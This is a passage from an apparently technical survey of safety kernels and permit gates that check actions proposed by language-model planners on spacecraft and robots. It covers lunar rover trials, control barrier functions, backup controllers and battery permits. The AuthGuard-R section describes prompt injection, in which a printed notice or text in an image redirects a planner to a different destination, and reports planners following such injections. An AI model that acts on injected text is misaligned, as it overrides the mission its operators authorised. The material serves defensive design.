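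AKR allows a reversible action unless it classifies one of the action's preconditions as false. For example, the rover can reach for a spare part where the inventory lists one, because it loses only some time if the shelf is empty. An irreversible action must wait until measurements confirm all its preconditions. If some are undecided, AKR looks for the quickest set of observations that would settle them before any deadline. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, while a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds, nearly all of it for review by flight controllers.

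Approval from Earth is another precondition, and only a reply can show whether it is met. In one mission, a power module has failed, the only spare is also dead, and the working modules are in units that are switched on. The rover can ask for approval and remove the failed module while it waits. If Earth will set 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send the request within 616.5 seconds. If Earth refuses, or it is too late to ask, the rover holds.

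Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that nothing changes between the last telemetry reading and the action. The trusted facts are also true at the start, and actions change only what their descriptions list, so everything AKR treats as true is true when the action begins.

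### How the lunar study tested it

The study included 254,000 quick mission-level trials, in which a search program replaced the language model and random draws decided whether actions succeeded. It also included 165 full-stack runs in a physics simulator, 121 of them with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. Seven of the sixteen missions were routine, six had an unexpected complication, one had two faults in succession, and two had wrong records.

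Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two other rules inside the same software. The K-replanner rule requires every precondition of an action to be verified, while the FF-Replan rule allows an action unless one of its preconditions has already been found false. The hazard figures below come from 21,000 quick trials per rule with error-free measurements. The other figures come from 27 full-stack runs per rule on the nine non-routine missions.

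| | AKR | K-replanner rule | FF-Replan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazardous action | 0 | 0 | about 7 percent |
| Successful runs | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time, relative to the fastest run on the same mission | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

Missing or inconclusive evidence led to far more hazardous actions than false evidence did. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 main trials in which the FF-Replan rule led to a hazardous action. The false precondition had never been checked in 1,405 of them, a check had been inconclusive in 616, and the precondition came from a wrong record in only 12.

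In the full-stack runs, AKR received 23 proposals for an irreversible action with an undecided precondition, four of them inserted by the experimenters, and withheld them all. The FF-Replan rule executed all 21 such proposals in its runs, and eight were hazardous. Zero failures in 23 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of about 12 percent, so the assurance comes mostly from the proof and the larger set of trials.

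The two baselines without a language model followed procedures in PLEXIL, a language for executing spacecraft plans. One set was written by hand, and the other with help from an automated planner called EUROPA. The original procedures completed none of the seven missions with complications or successive faults, whereas AKR succeeded in 20 of 21 runs. After engineers had seen the six complications and revised the procedures, the baselines completed four and six of those missions. They were also much faster at routine deliveries, with medians of 464 and 471 seconds against 1,201 for AKR. AKR was slower partly because of awkward timing. On one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed a 5.7-second plate reading, and putting the item down and picking it up again took about eight minutes.

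### Where the lunar result may not carry over

In the simulator, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72 percent) were wrong. In quick trials with deliberate errors, AKR executed no hazardous action at error rates up to 2 percent, but it executed hazardous actions in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5 percent and 4 of 1,000 at 10 percent. Those errors were independent, but a low Sun at the pole could blind several cameras at once. Huang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

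The mission clock also stopped while the language model was planning. The median AKR run included 744 seconds of planner calls, which is longer than the 616.5 seconds available for contacting Earth in most missions. Counting this time would not make AKR unsafe, but more runs might end in a hold. The same language model also answered questions about camera images, and those answers counted as measurements. Only 14 sensed values came from this source and all were correct, but using the same model for both tasks weakens the separation between the planner and the evidence.

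The label "reversible" can be wrong. The rover dropped items in 10 of 196 pick and place actions and could not pick them up from the ground. Five AKR runs failed with an item lying out of reach after an action labeled reversible. A spacecraft can reverse a turn, but it can't undo the damage if the turn sweeps a camera across the Sun and burns the detector. It can't recover spent propellant either. It would be safer to classify each action by the worst that could happen if the belief behind it is false.

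Viewed as a permit gate, AKR has beliefs, preconditions that act as constraints, and approval from the ground. Huang and colleagues do not describe signatures on the goals or on Earth's replies. Facts in AKR are true, false or undecided, and have no numerical error bounds.

### Depending on an estimator nobody has verified

A serious objection is that a small kernel, though it may be easy to verify, inherits the errors of any large navigation system that supplies its beliefs. The navigation software then belongs to the trusted computing base, which is no longer small.

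*Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) describes how a protective check on a Japanese X-ray satellite failed because it relied on the faulty estimate it should have caught. On 26 March 2016, after Hitomi had completed a turn, its attitude software calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour when it was not. The reaction wheels tried to counter this rotation, which made the satellite start rotating. The star tracker soon supplied the correct attitude, but the software ignored any reading more than 1 degree from its own estimate, and at that rate the estimate was 1 degree off in less than three minutes. A check on the Sun's direction should have put the satellite into safe mode, but it calculated the direction from the same estimate. When a later fallback fired the thrusters, incorrectly entered settings made the satellite spin faster until it broke apart.

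The best way to check a spacecraft's belief about its own state is with an independent sensor. Hitomi carried a separate Sun sensor that could have shown that its attitude estimate was wrong. Engineers left the sensor out of the check because its accurate field of view covered 20 degrees and normal operation allowed 30, so it might have triggered safe mode unnecessarily. JAXA's example of a better design uses a Sun sensor with a wider view. Operators who want an independent check may therefore need better hardware or have to accept more false refusals.

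Conservative bounds help with ordinary drift. If DEMOSAT-1's engineers double the assumed growth in error to 0.2 degrees per minute, a star image supports the 48-degree pointing for 12.5 minutes instead of 25. This adds some protection at the expense of some observing time. But no bound narrow enough to be useful would have covered Schiaparelli's error of 165 degrees.

The remaining option is to guarantee fewer things. A kernel can reserve its firmest limits for quantities that a simple sensor measures directly, such as temperature or the angle to the Sun, and require such measurements before any irreversible action. On DEMOSAT-1, the kernel could check the 45-degree limit with a Sun sensor, without relying on the navigation software. Checking whether a photograph falls inside the flood district would still depend on the estimated position and attitude. If that estimate is wrong, the satellite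 wastes a photograph, which the operators can probably tolerate.

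## Checking limits on motion and resources

Once the kernel has reliable information, it must determine whether a proposed action would break a limit, either while the action runs or afterwards. It can test the spacecraft's present state or project the action's effects forward. It can also let the proposer continue until recovery is about to become impossible, then hand over to a trusted backup controller. Or it can change the command just enough to respect the limits.

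| Method | Inputs | Guarantee | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-state test | Beliefs and limits | The limits hold now | One comparison per limit | Permits an action that makes a later breach unavoidable |
| Forward projection | Also the action and a model of its effects | The limits hold until the projection ends, if the model is right | One formula or simulation per proposal | Misses a breach just after the projection ends |
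| Switch to a backup | Also a backup controller and states in which it is known to be safe | The limits hold indefinitely, if the model is right | One formula, or a simulation of the backup at every update | Interrupts a harmless action |
| Minimal filter | A model of how commands change the margin to each limit | The limits hold indefinitely, if the model is right and an acceptable command always exists | A small optimisation problem at every update | Finds no command that satisfies every condition |

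### Testing the present and projecting forward

A present-state test takes the worst value within each estimate's error bound and compares it with the limit. This is enough for a condition that only has to hold at the start of an action, such as a camera being cool enough to switch on. The test fails when the spacecraft has momentum or when the action uses resources later.

Suppose DEMOSAT-1, the invented flood-mapping satellite, has a 60 watt-hour battery charged to 55 percent, or 33 watt-hours, and is about to spend 35 minutes in the Earth's shadow. Its basic equipment will use 7 watt-hours during the eclipse, and a proposed turn and photograph would use another 4. A check of the present charge alone would pass, because 55 percent is above the 40 percent minimum. But a projection to the end of the eclipse gives 22 watt-hours, or 37 percent, so the kernel rejects the action. A projection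 that ended when the camera switched off would have missed the problem.

Motion raises the same question of how far to look ahead. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated 12 kg CubeSats inspecting another satellite. One of their limits requires each CubeSat to be on a path that would miss the inspected satellite if its thrusters stopped working immediately. Checking this takes little computation because the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe how one satellite moves relative to another nearby in a circular orbit, give the drifting path directly. The check covers only the next 500 seconds of an orbit that takes about 102 minutes, so it would not detect a collision ten minutes ahead. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that they could guarantee safety for all time only by projecting the path forward indefinitely.

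### Safe sets

A kernel can avoid projecting the spacecraft's future indefinitely if engineers can identify a set of states that the spacecraft never has to leave. The set C of states that obey every limit, often called the safe set, doesn't qualify because it includes states from which a violation is unavoidable, such as that of a car speeding toward a wall two feet away.

In their tutorial on runtime assurance, Hobbs and colleagues call C the constraint set and define a safe set as a forward invariant part of C. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a spacecraft that starts inside it stays inside while that controller is running. The safe set therefore depends on the limits, the controller, and the available thrust. A satellite with weak thrusters has a smaller safe set than one with strong thrusters, even if both have the same limits.

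For straight-line braking, the safe set has a simple formula. A spacecraft that can slow down at a rate a, and is a distance d from the boundary, can stop in time if its speed v satisfies

v ≤ √(2ad)

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which applies these methods to an F-16 jet, reports that constructing such a set becomes quite difficult when control is bounded, as it is on any real vehicle.

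### A worked approach

Suppose the proposer wants to move straight toward another satellite, currently 100 m away. The operators have set a keep-out radius of 60 m. The thrusters can slow the spacecraft at 0.005 m/s², braking starts 10 seconds after the kernel orders it, and the measured range may be wrong by 5 m. If the kernel ordered braking immediately, the closest approach would be

closest approach = range − position error − speed × delay − speed² / (2 × braking)

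At 0.5 m/s this gives 100 − 5 − 5 − 25 = 65 m, so the action passes. At 0.6 m/s it gives 100 − 5 − 6 − 36 = 53 m, so the action fails. The highest speed that passes is about 0.54 m/s.

If the kernel approves motion at 0.5 m/s, then after 10 seconds the range is 95 m and the closest approach has shrunk to exactly 60 m, so the kernel must command braking at that point. A permit for this motion should expire within 10 seconds unless the kernel repeats the check.

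The calculation neglects relative orbital acceleration, the natural tendency of two nearby satellites to speed up or slow down relative to each other. Countering it would use part of the braking thrust, so Dunlap and colleagues subtract the worst case from the thrust before they calculate the braking distance. With their formula and their low Earth orbit, a range of 100 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s would take about 0.0013 m/s² from the 0.005 m/s² available for braking. The closest approach then falls to about 56 m, and the action that passed now fails. The highest acceptable speed drops to about 0.47 m/s.

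The formula also doesn't cover what happens after the spacecraft has stopped. If it stops directly ahead of or behind the other satellite on the same circular orbit, it will stay there until something disturbs it, but if it stops above or below, it will begin to drift immediately. A complete check must show that the spacecraft will end up where it can stay.

### Switching to a backup controller

The approach check is a simple form of switching that follows the Simplex rule, with full braking as the backup. The kernel can test in two ways whether the backup would still work after the proposed command.

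With explicit monitoring, engineers calculate the safe set before flight and give the kernel a function that describes it, such as the braking formula. The kernel predicts the next state and evaluates the function at that state. This takes little computing on board, but calculating the safe set may be intractable for a complicated spacecraft, and engineers often must use a much smaller set than the true one.

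Implicit monitoring checks each command by simulation, so the kernel doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. Engineers supply a backup controller and a backup set B, a small part of C where they have shown that the backup can hold the spacecraft indefinitely. At every update, the kernel predicts the state the proposed command would lead to, simulates the backup from that state for a time T, and checks that the path obeys every limit and ends in B. The kernel allows the command if the check passes and otherwise switches to the backup immediately. This switch is safe because the previous update already showed that the backup works from the current state.

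The states that pass this check form a safe set that nobody has had to write down. If φ(t; x) is the state after the backup has run for t seconds from state x, the set is

S = {x : φ(t; x) is in C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in B}

For a car, B could be all the states in which it has stopped somewhere safe. Spacecraft need a different B, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest using relative orbits. If a satellite has the right velocity for its position, it circles its neighbour in an ellipse without using its thrusters. B can include any such ellipse that lies entirely outside the keep-out zone. A tiny push would take the satellite off the ellipse, so the backup controller must be able to steer it back.

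A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, which is usually more accurate because prediction errors have less time to grow. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) notes that the size of the resulting safe set depends on the choice of backup set and controller. A poor choice makes the kernel reject some safe actions. The simulation checks the path only at separate moments, which *SafeSpace* (2026) notes is a looser test than checking the whole path. Engineers can compensate by using shorter time steps or adding a margin to each limit.

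Switching also tends to be abrupt. If the kernel returns control to the proposer as soon as the danger has passed, the proposer may steer straight back toward the limit, and control of the thrusters will then alternate between the proposer and the backup. A kernel can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

### Reachable sets and the ASTROS test

A single simulated path assumes that the thrusters and surroundings behave exactly as modelled. A reachable set allows for error by including every state the spacecraft could reach under any disturbance within a stated bound. If every state in the set is within the limits, the real path will be too, as long as disturbances stay within that bound.

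In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) used reachable sets to control where a spacecraft points. They tested the method on ASTROS, a platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology that floats almost without friction on air bearings and turns using 12 compressed-air thrusters. The platform carried a laser whose beam must never enter a ring about 5.5 m away. The ring marked the edge of a forbidden cone, 5 degrees from the cone's centre line. A real mission might protect a camera from the Sun in the same way.

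The thrusters could apply torques of up to 2 newton-metres about one axis and 0.5 about each of the other two. Abate and colleagues assumed that unknown disturbance torques would not exceed 0.02 newton-metres about any axis. They placed no conditions on the proposer, in this test a person with a joystick.

Before the test, they designed a backup controller that turned the laser away from the ring and they calculated a backup set for it. They used sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The proof covered every disturbance within the bound and showed that the backup would not need more torque than the thrusters could supply.

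During the test, the kernel-like part of the software checked the operator's current joystick command ten times a second. Each check modeled the operator holding that command for 0.6 seconds and the backup controller then running for 15 seconds. For every tenth of a second in that period, the software calculated a box containing all the states the platform might reach. The command went through if none of the 156 boxes touched the forbidden cone and the last one lay inside the backup set. Otherwise the backup controller took over.

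Exact reachable sets take too long to calculate in a control loop. Abate and colleagues instead simulated one larger system that tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable. These bounds define a box that contains every possible state. Because the box is bigger than the exact set, the check may refuse safe actions. Computing all 156 boxes took about 1 millisecond on average, a hundredth of the time between updates. A radiation-tolerant flight processor would probably take longer.

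The operator tried to steer the beam into the ring, and the software kept it out throughout the roughly one-minute run. At one intervention, 22.5 seconds into the run, the calculation showed that the backup would bring the platform into the backup set within 11 seconds, whatever the disturbance.

This is good evidence that the method can run in real time on hardware with a hostile or careless proposer, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform in orbit. The platform could only rotate, it had only one constraint, and 12 laboratory cameras measured its attitude accurately. The calculation started from a single estimated state, although the same mathematics can start from a box that covers the error bound on a belief. Of the parts of a permit gate, the system had a constraint, a measured state and a fallback, but no signed mission intent or permits.

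### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command, even if a slightly gentler version would have been safe. A filter looks for that gentler version. At each update, it solves this problem:

u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every i

Here x is the spacecraft's state and u is a candidate command, for example the thrust along three axes. U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, u_des is the proposer's command, and u_act is the command the filter sends on. ‖u − u_des‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the components of u and u_des, so minimising it keeps the change to the proposed command small.

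The second line keeps the spacecraft inside its safe set. Each hᵢ(x) is the margin to boundary i of that set, positive inside and zero at the edge. f(x) is the state's rate of change without thrust, and g(x)u adds the effect of the command. The gradient ∇hᵢ(x) gives how strongly the margin depends on each part of the state, so its product with f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α increases with the margin and is zero at the boundary.

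The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if, for some choice of α, at least one command in U meets this condition at every state in the safe set. The filter can then always find a command that satisfies that limit, and the safe set is forward invariant. Because the condition is linear in the commands, quadratic programming, a standard method, solves the problem quickly.

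The approach example shows how this works, if we ignore the delay and the orbital acceleration. Let d be the distance to the keep-out boundary after subtracting the position error, which is 35 m at the start. A suitable margin is h = 2 × 0.005 × d − v², which is zero when the spacecraft needs full braking to stop in time. If α(h) = 0.05h and the braking command is b, the condition becomes

b ≥ 0.005 − 0.05h / (2v)

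At 35 m and 0.5 m/s, h is 0.10 and the filter requires no braking, so the spacecraft may coast. If it were still moving at 0.5 m/s at 30 m, the filter would require at least half of full braking, and at 25 m it would require full braking. A switch would let the spacecraft coast to 25 m and then brake fully. A smaller multiplier in α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

The distance d alone would not work as the margin. Thrust changes speed immediately and distance only later, so the command would not appear in the condition and the filter could not act on it. The thruster limit causes a similar problem. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that an arbitrary safety function may fail the barrier condition, especially when the inputs are bounded. Including the stopping distance in h solved both problems here.

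If there is no such formula, a filter can use the implicit safe set from a backup controller. It simulates the backup and requires the margins along the simulated path to satisfy the barrier condition. This takes more computation than a switch because the filter must also calculate how a small change in the current command would alter the whole path.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) turns European Space Agency guidelines into barrier functions for catching a tumbling satellite. Separate filters handle the spacecraft's position, its attitude and its robotic arm, and each passes its corrected command to the next. The limits they enforce include a cone-shaped approach corridor and limits on the arm's joints. The results come from simulations of the final approach and capture at various tumbling rates.

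A filter doesn't work well in a permit gate, because a permit authorises one exact action and the filter produces a different one. Filters therefore belong in the lower layers, where they can refine an action that the kernel has already permitted. If a filter changes the action so much that it no longer serves its purpose, the proposer should have to submit a new action.

### How often the methods get in the way

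*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that all depend on a backup. Model predictive shielding is a switch that tests whether the backup would work after one short step, much as the ASTROS software does. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the proposer could continue before a switch to the backup, and accepts the command if any such time exists. The backup barrier filter adjusts the command using the implicit safe set.

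In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it. The robot's backup plan was to hide in a pocket at the side. The figures are averages over five trials.

| | Steps with the command unchanged | Reached the goal | Computing time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier filter | 28.8 percent | No | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3 percent | No | 1.3 ms |
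| gatekeeper | 87.5 percent | Yes | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms with parallel computing |

The two unsuccessful methods sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, which kept it safe but prevented useful progress. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the test, which mainly checks whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible rather than whether the proposer's own plan would have been safe. Even a filter designed to make the smallest possible change can therefore interfere a great deal if its backup is poorly chosen. Five trials in a hallway are limited evidence about spacecraft, but the same false refusals could occur on a satellite whose only backup is a full retreat.

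Looking further ahead is riskier for a permit gate than these results suggest. Even if gatekeeper finds that the backup would work after 60 seconds, the backup could still fail after 30. If the proposer crashes halfway, or the operators cancel the action, the spacecraft may be in a state from which the backup fails. Trusted software would need a copy of the planned commands to complete the 60 seconds without the proposer. A kernel that can't do this should require the backup to work at every point during the action.

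### When no command satisfies every limit

A spacecraft may be able to meet each of its limits separately but not all of them at once. Suppose it must brake at 0.003 m/s² or more to avoid a satellite ahead, but at no more than 0.002 m/s² to avoid one coming up behind. No braking rate satisfies both limits. Engineers therefore have to test barrier functions in combination, not just one at a time.

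Dunlap and colleagues ran randomised simulations of several inspecting satellites. They found no case in which a single filter controlling all the satellites could not keep every limit, but they found some failures when each satellite had its own filter. Their separation rule for two active satellites assumes that both will brake. If only one does, it needs twice the distance to stop, so a kernel should not rely on a neighbour's braking unless the neighbour is reliably obliged to brake.

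Propellant limits conflict with almost all the other limits, because meeting those, for example by avoiding a collision, can use propellant. Dunlap and colleagues leave the fuel limit out of the filter's safe set for this reason. A kernel could instead treat the remaining propellant as part of the state and reserve enough for the backup. The proposer could then use only the propellant above this reserve. In the approach example, stopping from 0.5 m/s uses 0.5 m/s of the spacecraft's remaining delta-v, the total velocity change its propellant still allows, and moving away again uses more.

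If the optimisation still finds no answer, the software must not send the solver's last output, and the choice of fallback matters more than the filter. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready for this case. With implicit monitoring, the kernel can also store the last backup path that passed its check and follow it to the end.

Another way to resolve a conflict is to relax something, which is acceptable only for preferences. A hard limit stays in the optimisation as a condition that every command must meet. For a preference, engineers add a variable s that measures how far the command falls short, and a penalty for it:

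minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + p·s², with s ≥ 0

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ −s for the preference

A larger weight p makes the software relax the preference less readily, but no finite weight makes it a hard limit. If engineers gave a keep-out zone such a variable, a proposed command that pushed hard enough toward the zone could still take the spacecraft into it.

Some rules mix a hard limit with a preference. Dunlap and colleagues lower a satellite's permitted speed as it approaches its target, to about 0.41 m/s at 100 m, partly to reduce the risk of a fast collision and partly so that the satellite moves slowly enough to inspect the target. Two separate rules would be better, one setting a hard limit based on stopping distance and the other a preferred speed for inspection.

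When two hard limits conflict in flight, one must take priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that responds to the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. Operators should set the order of priority before launch, as part of the mission intent, and the proposer should not be able to influence it.

### When the model is wrong

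Every guarantee beyond a check of the current state relies on a model of how the spacecraft moves. In the approach example, a thruster that delivers 20 percent less than expected reduces the closest approach from 65 m to about 59 m, which is inside the keep-out zone. Capturing another satellite is a more drastic case. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* notes that capture changes the spacecraft's mass distribution and how it moves. A safe set calculated before capture may therefore not be valid afterwards.

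The usual remedy is to add an unknown disturbance w to the model and require the barrier condition to hold for every w within a bound. If the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides, such as a box, checking the corners covers every disturbance in it.

Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, found that planning for the worst disturbance confines the spacecraft to part of its safe set, even when that disturbance doesn't occur. A controller that ignored this restriction might keep the spacecraft safe but prevent it from reaching its target. They designed their controller so that the spacecraft could still dock within the remaining space, and tested it in simulations of an asteroid landing and of docking in low Earth orbit.

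The disturbance bound is an assumption that the kernel can check in flight by comparing the measured change in speed after each thruster firing with the predicted change. If the difference exceeds the bound by more than sensor error can explain, the calculated safe set no longer applies. The kernel should then stop issuing permits that depend on that set and fall back on limits that allow for a much weaker thruster.

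## From a proposed action to a permit

When the proposer requests an action, the kernel must check that specific action against the signed intent, the beliefs and the limits. The spacecraft must then carry out exactly that action, because even a correct decision is no protection if the command changes on its way to the hardware.

### The request path

The proposer first puts its action into a standard form with only one possible encoding. A language model may suggest "run the flood classifier for nine minutes once we're in shadow", but the kernel accepts only a record with a command number, typed parameters, fixed units and a start time. It rejects a record with missing or unknown fields instead of guessing. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI on satellites, recommends similarly strict formats for the tools that a language model calls, with stated ranges of validity and side effects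 fixed in advance. The kernel should look up side effects such as power use in a table that engineers reviewed on the ground, because a proposer that could declare its own power use could get a power-intensive task approved by understating it.

Next, the kernel checks that it has a valid intent record for this spacecraft and gathers the beliefs it needs, leaving out any that are too old or too uncertain. It should copy the record and these beliefs into its own memory and use that snapshot for the whole decision. Otherwise a new intent record could arrive midway, and the kernel might check authority against version 41 and budgets against version 42.

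The kernel then checks authority and safety separately, because an action can pass one check and fail the other. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot with a signed mission to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera captures a printed notice saying that all packages should go to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anything, so a safety check passes the new route, but an authorisation check rejects it because the signed mission names Station 101. In this design, every value carries a label showing where it entered the system, and only authenticated operators or supervisors can set a field such as the destination.

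In a preliminary test, two language models acting as planners followed an injected change of mission in 109 of 240 attacks, and the authorisation check rejected all 109 resulting actions. No robot or simulator carried out the plans. On a satellite, the equivalent attack might be text in an image that causes the proposer to photograph a different district.

The kernel can permit a proposed action, deny it, defer it until a measurement or an approval arrives, or modify it. Modification, which Hobbs and colleagues use in STARS, makes sense for a thrust level, but a classifier that needs 20 minutes may produce nothing if it gets only nine. For tasks, the kernel should therefore suggest the change and let the proposer submit a new request. Deferral to the ground should depend on the type of action. *Satellite Intelligence* recommends that flight software or ground operators give the final authorisation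 according to safety classes that people set in advance, so that the language model cannot influence which approval it needs.

Finally, a trusted component called the command dispatcher sends the permitted command to the hardware. The kernel writes its log entry before the dispatcher acts, so a crash during the action can't erase the record of the decision. The entry should hold the proposal, the intent version, the beliefs with their ages, the margin to each limit and the verdict. AuthGuard-R links the entries in a chain using hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the data change, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the spacecraft should send the latest hash to the ground at each contact.

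### One battery decision

Suppose a CubeSat with a 40-watt-hour battery is about to enter a 35-minute eclipse. The battery is 35 percent charged, and the operators have set a minimum of 20 percent. The basic equipment draws 6 W, and the proposer wants to start an image classifier that draws another 8 W.

Let q be the charge reading in percent, e the largest amount by which it may be too high, and t the length of the task in minutes. The charge at the end of the eclipse is then at least

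q − e − 100 × (6 × 35/60 + 8 × t/60) / 40

The basic equipment uses 8.75 percentage points during the eclipse, and each minute of the task uses a third of a point. The third column below allows for the reading being 3 points too high.

| Length of task | Expected charge after the eclipse | Worst-case charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 19.6 percent | 16.6 percent | Deny |
| 15 minutes | 21.3 percent | 18.3 percent | Deny, or defer until there is a better reading |
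| 9 minutes | 23.3 percent | 20.3 percent | Permit |

With a perfect reading, the longest acceptable task would be 18.75 minutes. The 3-point error reduces that to 9.75 minutes. If a second method of estimating the charge reduced the error to 1 point, the 15-minute task would pass at 20.3 percent. A better battery monitor may therefore help this mission more than a more capable proposer.

The nine-minute task passes by only a quarter of a percentage point, or 0.1 watt-hours, and the other figures in the formula have errors too. The worst case falls just below the floor if a heater raises the basic load from 6 W to 6.2 W, or if the battery has aged and holds 38 watt-hours instead of 40. A real kernel would need bounds on the loads and the capacity as well as the charge, and with those bounds it might well deny the nine-minute task.

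### What the permit contains

If those figures are exact and only the charge reading is uncertain, the kernel can issue a permit like this:

| Field | Content for the nine-minute task (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Permit number | 7316, never used again |
| Command | Run classifier 3 on images 210 to 240 for 540 seconds, with a hash of the command, the classifier and the images |
| Intent | Version 12 |
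| Required state | Charge reading of at least 34.8 percent, no more than 5 seconds old |
| Start window | The first 30 seconds of the eclipse; the permit expires afterwards |
| Reserved energy | 1.2 watt-hours |
| Boot number | 88 |
| Authentication | A code computed with a key that only the kernel and the dispatcher hold |

The hash has to cover everything that determines what the command does. A permit to "run stored sequence 7" gives no protection if the proposer can edit sequence 7 afterwards. The age limit on the reading is short because the task's entire margin is a quarter of a point, and the basic equipment alone uses that much each minute.

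Unlike the intent, a permit doesn't need a digital signature and can use a simpler shared key. The dispatcher could forge permits with that key, but this wouldn't let it do anything new because it already controls the hardware.

Designs in other fields use similar lists. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate for software agents that either rejects a call or returns an "execution lease". The authority behind the lease specifies the operation, a budget, an expiry, a snapshot of the trusted state and a policy version.

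The most detailed parallel is *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which specifies a protocol through which AI agents would operate instruments in chemistry and materials laboratories. The protocol exists only as a design. It sorts operations into four safety classes, from emergency stops to hazardous work with lasers or high voltage. The instrument's software does not start a hazardous operation until it has received a token signed by a human safety authority and confirmation that its interlocks are closed.

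The token contains a hash of the exact parameters together with the names of the instrument and the operation. Before computing the hash, the software converts every value to standard units and sorts the parameters by name, so that two descriptions of the same operation produce the same hash. An agent approved for a scan up to 80 degrees can't use the token for 90, because the hash no longer matches. Each token also carries a single-use number. The instrument stores the number until the token expires and rejects any second use.

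On a spacecraft, a reboot must not make a used permit valid again, just as it must not make an old intent record valid again. LAP has a related safeguard, a counter that goes up whenever an instrument gets a new user, so that requests from the previous user fail. The boot number in the permit above similarly makes permits issued before a restart fail. A spacecraft permit would also need a field for a required state, such as a minimum charge. LAP's token has no such field because the instrument checks its interlocks separately.

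LAP lets emergency stops bypass reservations, so a lock can never keep a dangerous instrument running. The dispatcher can likewise switch off a classifier at any time without a permit. On a spacecraft, though, cutting the thrusters during a braking burn could cause a collision, so engineers have to decide for each action whether stopping it is always allowed.

### Between the check and the execution

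Some time always passes between the kernel's decision and the command's arrival at the hardware. Suppose a heater switches on after the kernel has approved the nine-minute task, and the charge reading drops to 34.5 percent before the task starts. The task would now end at 19.8 percent in the worst case. The kernel's decision was right when made, but the dispatcher must still reject the command, which it can do by comparing one reading with the 34.8 percent in the permit.

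Permits can also conflict with each other. If the proposer submits two nine-minute tasks and the kernel checks each against the present charge, both pass. Running both in sequence would leave the battery at 17.3 percent in the worst case. The kernel therefore has to issue the first permit and reserve its energy in a single step that no other decision can interrupt. It releases the energy if the permit expires unused.

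A software error or an attack may also change the command. If a dispatcher checks a command in shared memory and then reads it again to send it, it may send something different. It should copy the command into its own memory, hash the copy, and send that copy. *Autonomy in Check* (2026) uses a similar division of labour for network security. Only one component can change the network's enforcement rules, and it verifies a signed approval record before every change. The planner that proposed the change has no access to those rules.

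The dispatcher should mark a permit as used before it sends the command. If the computer resets between the two steps, the spacecraft misses the action, but the proposer can submit it again and the kernel checks it against fresh readings. If the dispatcher sent the command first, a reset might make the spacecraft perform the action twice, which is usually worse for a thruster firing.

These tests shorten the gap but don't eliminate it. Even the lunar rover proof by Huang and colleagues holds only if nothing changes after the last telemetry reading. A spacecraft's limits need enough margin to cover whatever can happen in the remaining seconds, and a long action needs repeated checks while it runs. The dispatcher could stop the classifier as soon as the charge falls faster than the kernel predicted.

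### Glass Box on the same battery

Glass Box, the simulated gate for CubeSats, is structured like a permit gate but issues no permit. Its six rules cover spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation, and the neural network's confidence. In Barma and colleagues' design, failing the spare power, radiation or confidence rule triggers a flag, which substitutes a safe default, and failing any of the other three triggers a block.

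The battery rule checks only the current charge, so at 35 percent it allows the 20-minute, 15-minute and nine-minute tasks. One of the seven additional rules about behaviour over time forbids running the neural network while the charge is below 20 percent, but it doesn't block the 20-minute task either. That task would finish with 23.3 percent left, and the basic equipment would drain the battery below the floor about 13 minutes later, when the network was already off.

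The power rule has the opposite problem, because in eclipse it flags even safe tasks. It requires solar generation to exceed the total load by at least 0.5 W, but the paper's formula sets generation to zero in eclipse, so no load can pass. Glass Box would therefore flag all three tasks if they started in shadow, including the safe one, and substitute a default that also draws power and breaks the same rule. If the tasks started in sunlight just before the eclipse, and the panels supplied enough power, the rule would pass all three.

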